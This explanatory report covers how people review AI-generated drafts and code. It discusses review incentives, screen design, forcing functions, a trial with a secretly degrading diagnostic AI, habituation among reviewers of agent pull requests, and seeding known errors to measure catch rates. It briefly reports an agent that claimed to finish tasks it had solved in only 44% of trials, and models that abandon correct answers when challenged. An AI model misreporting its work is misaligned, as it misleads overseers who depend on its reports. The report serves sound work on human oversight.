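Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million patent applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Examiners at a senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior one. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling the time for every application would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Promotion also brings experience, which might change how examiners decide, but experience alone would not obviously lead them to grant weaker patents.

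The same incentive is easy to see in the support queue. Suppose one team spends 55 seconds on each draft and catches 60% of errors, while another spends 10 seconds. On the same search curve, the faster team catches about 15%:

| Time per draft | Review time for 500 drafts | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 7.6 hours | 8 |
| 10 seconds | 1.4 hours | 17 |

Judged only by speed, the faster team is more than five times as good. It saves 6.2 hours of review but lets 9 more errors through. In Lijo's example, each error takes 600 minutes to deal with, so those 9 take 90 hours. If an escaped error took less than about 42 minutes to fix and did no other harm, the faster team would save time overall. Choosing the right speed therefore requires an honest estimate of the time and other harm that errors cause.

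The retailer could keep its target of 95% within four hours and add a minimum catch rate, measured by placing known errors in the queue. Teams should have to meet both. If a team meets the speed target but misses the catch rate, the retailer should first check whether the team has too much work. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rewarding good oversight directly.

How the organisation uses the quality measure may matter too. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their initial decisions but became worse at judging when to follow AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, small rewards together with feedback on correct answers raised the share of people who overturned wrong answers by 19 percentage points. The tasks differed, and the experiments did not separate the effects of the rewards and the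 feedback. On this evidence, showing reviewers which errors they missed is a better first step than fining them.

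## Designing the review screen so that errors are found

People catch more errors when checking a claim takes much less work than redoing the task, which explains many of the successes and failures of review screens. A reviewer with two minutes for a draft may spend most of that time looking for the order record. If the record is already open beside the draft, the reviewer can spend the two minutes comparing them.

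### The cost of checking

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 50 papers for Microsoft in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024). They argued that generative AI produces so much text that people give up evaluating it and treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. Their main remedy was to reduce the effort of checking. Confirming a spell checker's correction, for example, is easier than finding the mistake in the text. They considered explanations, signs of uncertainty and cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people and make them think before they accept an answer. They warned that each can backfire and that using all of them at once may overload people.

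The effort needed to check an AI system's answer affects how much people over-rely on it. In experiments, people had to find a way through a maze with the help of an AI system's suggested solution. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, overreliance fell when the maze was hard and a coloured line showed the suggested path. It did not fall when hard mazes came with complicated explanations or when easy mazes came with simple ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

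In Lijo's model, if a better screen halved the time needed to find an error in the earlier example, the best checking time at a 4% error rate would fall from nearly 8 minutes to about 5.6, and the catch rate would rise from 79% to 89%.

### Sources and explanations

The best evidence on source links comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In this experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither:

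| Shown with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers | Time, wrong answers | Time, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% | 53 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% | 63 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Sources | 68% | 73% | 83 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Both | 77% | 80% | 86 seconds | 78 seconds |

Showing sources alone helped people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It added 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in rejecting wrong answers.

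Even with sources, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests showing the relevant passage on the screen instead of a link to it. The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but a model can invent a citation, so software should copy the passage from the record itself.

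Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83% of those with consistent explanations. A workbench could therefore check each draft for internal contradictions and flag them.

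Passi and colleagues had been more hopeful about explanations, particularly those designed for checking. They cite an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries. In another, showing the case both for and against a claim improved accuracy by about 20% where a one-sided explanation was wrong. In a third, background information from outside the model reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. All of these gave people something to check the answer against. Ordinary explanations mostly support the answer, and a later review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists two common types as having no effect on reliance: those that point to similar examples and those that point to the inputs that influenced the AI.

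Explanations meant to help people check a model's output can also mislead them. Passi and colleagues note that people found these explanations convincing even when they contained contradictions or made-up information. Asking the model "Are you sure?" is also a poor check, because models often apologise and abandon a correct answer when challenged.

Designers can also show only part of an explanation, so that people must work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial solutions worked better than no explanation but worse than the complete solution. When the complete solution is easy to check, hiding part of it only makes checking harder.

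### Highlights, test results and checklists

Highlighting part of a draft draws the reviewer's eye to it, which saves time if the errors are there. Passi and colleagues cite two experiments in which the highlights marked the words a model had been least sure of. This more than doubled accuracy among people researching cars, especially when the model was wrong, but made no difference for programmers completing code. The programmers did finish faster, and their code did better in tests, when the highlights marked the code they would probably need to edit.

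Later results are also inconsistent. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, marking uncertain words made people reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, it made people agree with the model more. Highlighting seems most useful when it marks something the reviewer can act on, such as a date that differs from the order record.

A screen can also highlight whatever differs from an approved template. If a 300-word letter contains only 40 new words, the reviewer can concentrate on those. The screen should also show deletions, because a missing paragraph about cancellation rights would otherwise be invisible. This suggestion is based on reasoning rather than on any of these experiments. Highlighting could also falsely reassure reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a reviewer who sees passing tests and a short list of code changes,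 but perhaps not the riskiest decisions.

Test results save the reviewer effort only if the test ran on the current version and would have failed if that version was wrong. An AI agent's own report that it has finished is a poor substitute. The same monograph describes a model that submitted work in every trial but, according to an external check, had solved the task in only 44% of them. In the life insurer's case, a test that compared the letter to the former smoker with the model's case summary would pass, because both contain the same misreading. As with a "reviewed" label, the screen should show which items the software compared.

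Checklists in fields such as aviation and medicine make people stop and think at a critical point. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with 214 people, who reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained an error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

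People given the assumptions questions accepted faulty work least often, and people given the what-if questions accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that either set of questions is better than none. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the paper reports lower odds of an accurate verdict with the assumptions questions than with no questions, which conflicts with the raw averages. The assumptions questions did not add to people's mental load. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions didn't match their results.

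Having reviewers enter facts in a checklist is probably better than having them tick boxes, because software can compare their entries with the draft.

### Forced delay and judging first

The main early evidence for both devices is *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In this experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first and then revise it.

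When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with one of the forcing devices. The devices also reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works best.

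Forcing did not improve results overall. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it hurt when the AI was right, with success falling from roughly 72% to 67%. If the support team saw the same changes, reviewers would catch about 4 more of the day's 20 wrong drafts and needlessly alter about 24 more of the 480 correct ones. That might be worthwhile for refunds, but hardly for parcel updates.

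A fixed delay of 30 seconds per draft would also add more than four hours to a day of 500 drafts, and reviewers could spend the wait looking at their phones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that a forced pause that appeared only when people's trust in the AI was high reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. A workbench can't measure how much a reviewer trusts the system, but it could impose a pause when someone tries to approve a draft faster than anyone could read it.

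Judging first had smaller effects on professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for signs of disease in X-rays. The AI's flags appeared either from the start or after the radiologists had recorded their own findings. For findings that experts usually agree on, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average. Those who judged first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so they followed less of its bad advice but also missed out on good advice.

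*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The model alone did at least as well as either group, so the trial mainly measures how much worse physicians do when they make less use of good advice.

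Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's analysis seemed to draw on the physician's answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A workbench should therefore withhold the reviewer's first answer from the model until the model has finished its analysis.

Reviewers also need enough time to judge first. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who started without a language model worked through more documents while writing and could use the model afterwards as a check, but they benefited little when time was short. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, answering first took 14 seconds longer under time pressure. The same delay on each of 500 drafts a day would add almost two hours.

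### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested having people judge each case before seeing the verdict of an AI system that got steadily worse. *npj Digital Medicine* published their randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, on 13 November 2026. The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could listen again and revise their answer.

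The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had edited its verdicts so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten cases, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the verdict first. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half of the sounds were normal.

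People's first answers, given before they saw the AI's verdict, did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. From the second block onwards, these answers were more accurate than the final, AI-assisted ones. People could apparently still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but gave up correct answers when the AI's verdict was different. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system.

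### Why judging first did not help

A lack of skill doesn't explain the result well. Almost half of the participants reported no professional experience, and in the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. But the participants did well unaided, and adjusting for experience and self-rated skill did not change the conclusions. They seem to have had trouble sticking to a correct answer.

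*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found the same problem in a simulated legal task. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right at first and 43% were right after seeing it. Only 10 ended up with the AI's verdict, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Among people who saw the AI's assessment first, 34% were right, not significantly different from 43%. A second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

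The way the heart-sound system failed may explain part of the result. The AI in the meal experiment was wrong in a quarter of cases throughout, whereas this one went from mostly right to always wrong within 40 cases. People who judged first would have repeatedly disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system, and may have concluded that they were getting worse themselves. This could explain a poor last block, but judging first brought no significant gain over the whole trial either. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may also have contributed. The researchers can't separate the effect of the AI's total failure from that of the mismatched pictures.

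The trial was also small, with 24 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial therefore does not establish that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely under these conditions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing devices failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, so small numbers are not the only reason for disappointing results.

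Another possible explanation is that people had no easy way to settle a disagreement with the AI. Someone who doubts the AI's assessment of a meal can check the picture again for bread or rice, but the trial's participants could only replay the same difficult recording. The legal task fits this explanation less well, because most of its witness statements were clear.

In the heart-sound and legal experiments, people did the extra thinking and then let the AI override it. Passi and colleagues had worried in 2024 about the opposite problem, that forcing extra thinking would make people underrely on AI. A first judgement is therefore most useful if the software saves it and acts on any disagreement with the AI, instead of relying on the same person to defend it.

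### A review screen for one letter

The insurer might combine these devices when reviewing the letter that quotes a former smoker €62 a month instead of €38. As in the earlier arrangement with one case owner, the underwriter first sees only the applicant's form, now with boxes for her smoking status and the premium. The draft letter appears once the underwriter has filled in both boxes.

| Part of the screen | What the underwriter sees | Reason | Basis |
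|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | The form and two empty boxes | The draft can't influence the first answer | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Automatic comparison | "You entered €38. The letter says €62. A second underwriter will decide." | People may give up a correct answer | Judgement, drawing on the heart-sound and legal experiments |
| Evidence beside each claim | "Smoker" next to the line on the form that says she gave up eight years ago | Comparing the two takes seconds | Experiment on source links; showing the passage itself is judgement |
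| Highlighted differences | Words added to or deleted from the approved template | There is less to read closely | Judgement |
| Test results | "Premium matches the price table for smokers. Smoking status not tested." | The underwriter knows what remains to be checked | Judgement |
| One open question | "What does this applicant need to know that the letter leaves out?" | Omissions are hard to see | Judgement; similar questions have not clearly beaten having none |
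| "Correct" beside "Release" | Both take one click | People correct less when it takes extra effort | Experiment on data labelling |

The screen leaves out the model's reasons for the premium, because explanations made people accept more wrong answers. It also has no general disclaimer or fixed delay, since entering the two facts already slows the underwriter down at a useful point.

The evidence column works only if the software finds the right line on the form. If the model selects the passage, it may select one that supports its own misreading. It is safer to link each claim to a fixed field on the form, show the applicant's original words from that field, and indicate when the field is empty.

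Some letters need less than this. A change-of-address confirmation, for example, needs only the new address next to the customer's request. Judging first is worth the effort when a few facts determine the outcome and the reviewer can find them in a record. It makes little sense for a letter's wording, because two good writers would produce different text.

No one has tested this combination, and even the devices with experimental support may become less effective with use. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly evaluated forcing and reflection prompts within single sessions. After a year of reviewing applications mostly from non-smokers, an underwriter might enter "non-smoker" without reading the form. The comparison would then miss any smoker whom the model had also recorded as a non-smoker.

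## Measuring whether reviewers still check

If an insurer's underwriters stop reading application forms, the approval figures will probably not show it. Most of the letters they review are right, so they approve most of them whether or not they read the forms.

The support queue shows how little an approval rate reveals. If 4% of drafts are wrong and reviewers stop 60% of those and no others, they approve 97.6% of all drafts. Suppose the approval rate then rises to 98.8%. Either the supplier has halved the error rate, or reviewers now catch half as many errors:

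1 − 0.02 × 0.60 = 98.8%

1 − 0.04 × 0.30 = 98.8%

With the better system, 4 wrong replies a day reach customers. With the less careful reviewers, 14 do.

### Rising approval of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (June 2026) encountered this problem in real reviews. It used records of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents submitted to public GitHub projects during about seven months of 2025. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

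Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth. Formal requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the remaining reviews were comments without a verdict. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between when a request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the early half of reviewers' records to 13.5 hours in the late half. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

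In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than human-written code in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below approval of agents' code, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. However, these are monthly totals, which do not track individual reviewers.

The paper considers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust. They may have had growing backlogs, which they eventually cleared by approving. Or they may have got used to approving and stopped looking closely. The paper favours the third explanation, habituation, partly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable rates did not comment less.

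That evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment largely on problems, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. Approval followed a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that steady improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. The paper acknowledges that the agents received updates during the period and that it has no direct measure of code quality, without which nobody can tell whether more defects were getting through.

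### What a rejection rate can prove

A team that knows how often its system is wrong can learn more from the same kind of records. Suppose 8% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject 3%. Even if every rejected output was wrong, at least 5% of all outputs pass with errors, and the catch rate is at most:

3% ÷ 8% = 37.5%

The real figure may be much lower. If a third of the rejected outputs were correct, reviewers caught only 2 of every 8 errors, or 25%. A correction counts as a rejection here only if it removed the error.

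Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats it as a warning sign when someone never overrides a machine known to make errors, because that person is not reviewing. A rejection rate equal to the error rate does not show whether reviewers caught the errors. If 8% of outputs are wrong and reviewers reject 8%, they may have caught every error or none. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends examining the reasons for rejections and some individual cases as well as the rates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a separate rate for each type of action, because a rise in one type can hide a fall in another when the rates are combined.

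The error rate has to come from someone other than the reviewers, such as an expert who carefully checks a random sample of drafts before review. If 8% of a sample of 500 drafts contain errors, the true rate could be as low as 5.6%, and the catch rate could then be as high as 53%. Complaints are a poor substitute because many customers never complain.

An auditor can also reread drafts after release. Suppose the support team handles 10,000 drafts in a month, and reviewers catch 240 errors. The auditor rereads 500 of the released drafts and finds 8 errors. That suggests reviewers missed about 156 errors in the month and caught 61%. But because this estimate is based on only 8 errors, the true catch rate could be from about 44% to 75%. Halving that range would require rereading roughly 2,000 drafts.

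### Seeding errors step by step

Seeded errors need far fewer readings, because the team already knows which drafts are wrong. The team first chooses realistic errors, ideally ones the system has made. Lijo planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with transposed digits. The retailer might plant another order's delivery date, or a refund of €54 instead of €45.

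Errors that test reviewers well are harder to make than one might expect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the models found them easily. Making better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated a key measure. The retailer could similarly delete the deadline for returning a parcel. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of several types, from subtle to blatant, with only a few in each copy. It warns that such a mix may not match the errors that occur naturally.

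A seeded draft has to look like any other. It needs a plausible customer and an order record with a history, and it should arrive at an ordinary time. Reviewers will soon notice if every test order number begins with 999. Ghanem recommends keeping the set of planted errors secret and changing it regularly.

Software must stop any draft seeded with an error from being released, whichever button the reviewer presses. The safest method is to plant the error in a copy and block that copy from the mail server, so that the real customer still gets a correct reply. The team should first test the block with a harmless draft. The team should also avoid planting any error that could injure someone if the block failed, and keep seeded drafts out of customer histories and training data.

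Each review has one of four outcomes, as in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*: the reviewer catches an error, misses one, rejects a correct draft or approves a correct draft. An edit that leaves the planted error in place counts as a miss. The team needs to count rejections of correct drafts too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

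Finally, the reviewer gets feedback. As soon as they decide, the workbench shows the planted error next to the record that reveals it.

The number of seeded errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate near p, the number needed to estimate it to within d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 61.5, so the support team needs to plant 62. A margin of 5 points would take 246. The team could plant the 62 at about three a day for a month, and at 55 seconds each they would take reviewers less than an hour in total.

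Sixty-two errors are enough to measure a team's catch rate but too few to compare individual reviewers. If four reviewers share them, each sees about 15, and a reviewer who catches 12 of 15 could have a true catch rate of anywhere between about 55% and 93%. Even for the whole team, a drop in the catch rate of less than about 15 percentage points from one month to the next could be due to chance.

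### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used the same method for many years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system shows that it was fictional. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results. Airport managers check each screener's score every month and send anyone below a target for remedial training. TSA may replace images that nearly all screeners spot, and it reassesses those they often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult.

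Airports do this because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which cutting the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity made people much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but did not consistently make them worse at telling targets from everything else.

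Feedback after every item made this bias stronger, probably because it nearly always confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A workbench should therefore give reviewers feedback on seeded drafts, but not on every correct approval.

It is less clear whether planting targets improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search displays of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment with 81 people, planting extra targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If reading drafts works the same way, planting only wrong delivery dates will do little to help reviewers notice missing sentences.

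Chen and Howe (2016) got less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared one reader who saw many planted targets with two independent readers and a third person to settle disagreements, the system that Australian breast screening uses. Their participants were not radiologists and searched for letters or blurred discs. Planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell whether a target was present. In the letter search, people shown planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader system. Planting targets may therefore work partly by making people more willing to reject what they review, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction.

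These experiments also used far more planted targets than a review team would. In Becker's first experiment, 50 of every 300 displays were planted, which raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. Three seeded drafts a day would raise the retailer's share of wrong drafts only from 4% to about 4.6%, and reaching 25% would take 140 seeded drafts a day. Three a day would let a team measure its catch rate but would probably not improve it much, except perhaps through the feedback.

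Evidence from airports is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that had not. But performance data from the US system are classified, so outsiders cannot check how well it works today.

GAO's audit also shows how such a programme can fail. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results. TSA blamed this partly on new X-ray machines that had run for long periods without projection because of software problems. In separate covert tests, local officials sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that staff had recognised the local testers, which would have inflated the earlier pass rates. A retailer should therefore check each month that the planned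 number of seeded drafts entered the queue, and have someone outside the team run the programme.

### Second readers, approval runs and reading time

A team can also measure checking with a blind second review, where a second reviewer judges a sample of drafts without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. If the second reviewer finds 24 wrong drafts and the first had stopped 15 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is roughly 63%. This estimate is probably too high, because both reviewers are likely to miss the hardest errors. Chen and Howe note earlier research in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

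The sample must include approved drafts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing some cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, and having reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing. Writing a reason for all 500 drafts a day would take too long, but the workbench could prompt for one on a few chosen at random.

*Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and adding a second inspection when one reviewer approves many items in a row. How long a run should trigger that inspection depends on the error rate. Suppose a reviewer handles 2,000 drafts a month, of which 4% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and rejects nothing else would still approve 200 in a row at least once in about three months out of ten. One who catches 10% would do so almost every month. A run of 200 is therefore a good reason to reread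 some of those drafts, but it does not prove carelessness.

Very short reading times can prove that nobody checked, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on an average denial. Long times are weak evidence of checking, because a reviewer may leave a draft open during a phone call. Averages can also hide rushed approvals. If someone approves 40% of drafts in 3 seconds and spends 90 seconds on each of the others, the median is 90 seconds. The team should track the share of decisions made faster than anyone could read the draft and open the record. Once reviewers know about this measure, some may wait before clicking, so the team should compare it with the catch rate on seeded errors.

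### Distrust, artificial errors and surveillance

Staff may see seeded errors as traps. The organisation can avoid deceiving them by announcing the practice without revealing which drafts are seeded. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners reported that projected threats made their work more engaging. High stakes can undo this benefit. Screeners could lose their jobs for failing their annual certification test, and GAO reports that they found parts of it so stressful that it affected their performance. TSA later added practice runs and spread the test over the year.

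A more technical objection is that people may learn to spot the fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected threats on average, but they might do worse with real ones. The retailer could test its seeded drafts by mixing them with ordinary wrong drafts and asking a few people to pick out the seeded ones. If they do better than chance, the seeded drafts need to be more realistic.

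Seeded errors may be easier to catch than the model's own, even when reviewers can't tell which errors were planted. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the model's own errors by the miss rate on seeded ones. If reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors but an audit of released drafts suggests they miss 40% of the model's own, the ratio is 2. The seeded catch rate can then still show whether checking is getting better or worse, but the team should not use it to estimate how many errors reach customers.

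The surveillance objection is strongest when scores affect pay or dismissal. EU rules require remedial training for airport screeners who fall below a minimum score. A support team has less reason to judge individuals, and 15 seeded drafts are too few to do it fairly. People who share a checking task seem to do better with feedback on their own performance, so a reasonable compromise is to show reviewers their own results and managers only the team's. The organisation should agree with staff in advance who can see the records and how long it will keep them.

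### When the catch rate falls

The organisation should decide in advance what catch rate it will accept. Suppose the retailer requires 60% and reviewers catch 29 of 62 seeded errors, or 47%. The true rate is probably between 35% and 59%, so this is unlikely to be bad luck. The retailer should first recheck recently released drafts that could contain the same kinds of error, and then look for the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the point that the right response depends on why review is failing. The other measurements can help to identify the reason:

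| What the measurements show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most misses come in busy hours, with short reading times | Too many drafts | Reduce the volume or add reviewers |
| Reviewers miss one kind of error and rarely open the record that reveals it | Checking takes too much effort | Put the record beside the claim |
| Reviewers open the record but misunderstand it | They lack knowledge | Retrain them with examples of real errors |
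| Experienced reviewers with enough time still miss the errors | People can't recognise them from what they see | Stop the AI from handling those cases |
| None of these changes raises the catch rate | Review is not working | Stop claiming that a person reviews the output |

Retraining is the right response only when reviewers lack knowledge, because training does not prevent complacency. Managers may be tempted to start with it anyway because it leaves the workload and the software unchanged. After any change, the team needs about 62 more seeded errors to find out whether the change worked. TSA, by contrast, sent airports recommendations based on its covert tests but did not track whether the airports followed them.

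The safest choice can be to stop claiming that a person reviews the system's output. Ghanem argues that an organisation should not count someone as oversight if they lack the competence, information or time to do the job. He also predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample of a tightly limited system's actions will catch more errors than having a person approve every one, though nobody has yet tested this directly. The retailer could release routine parcel updates without review, audit a sample and remove the "reviewed" labels. The insurer has less freedom with its premiums, because a mistake there costs the customer far more. If its underwriters cannot reliably catch the model's mistakes, it should stop using the model to set premiums until they can.
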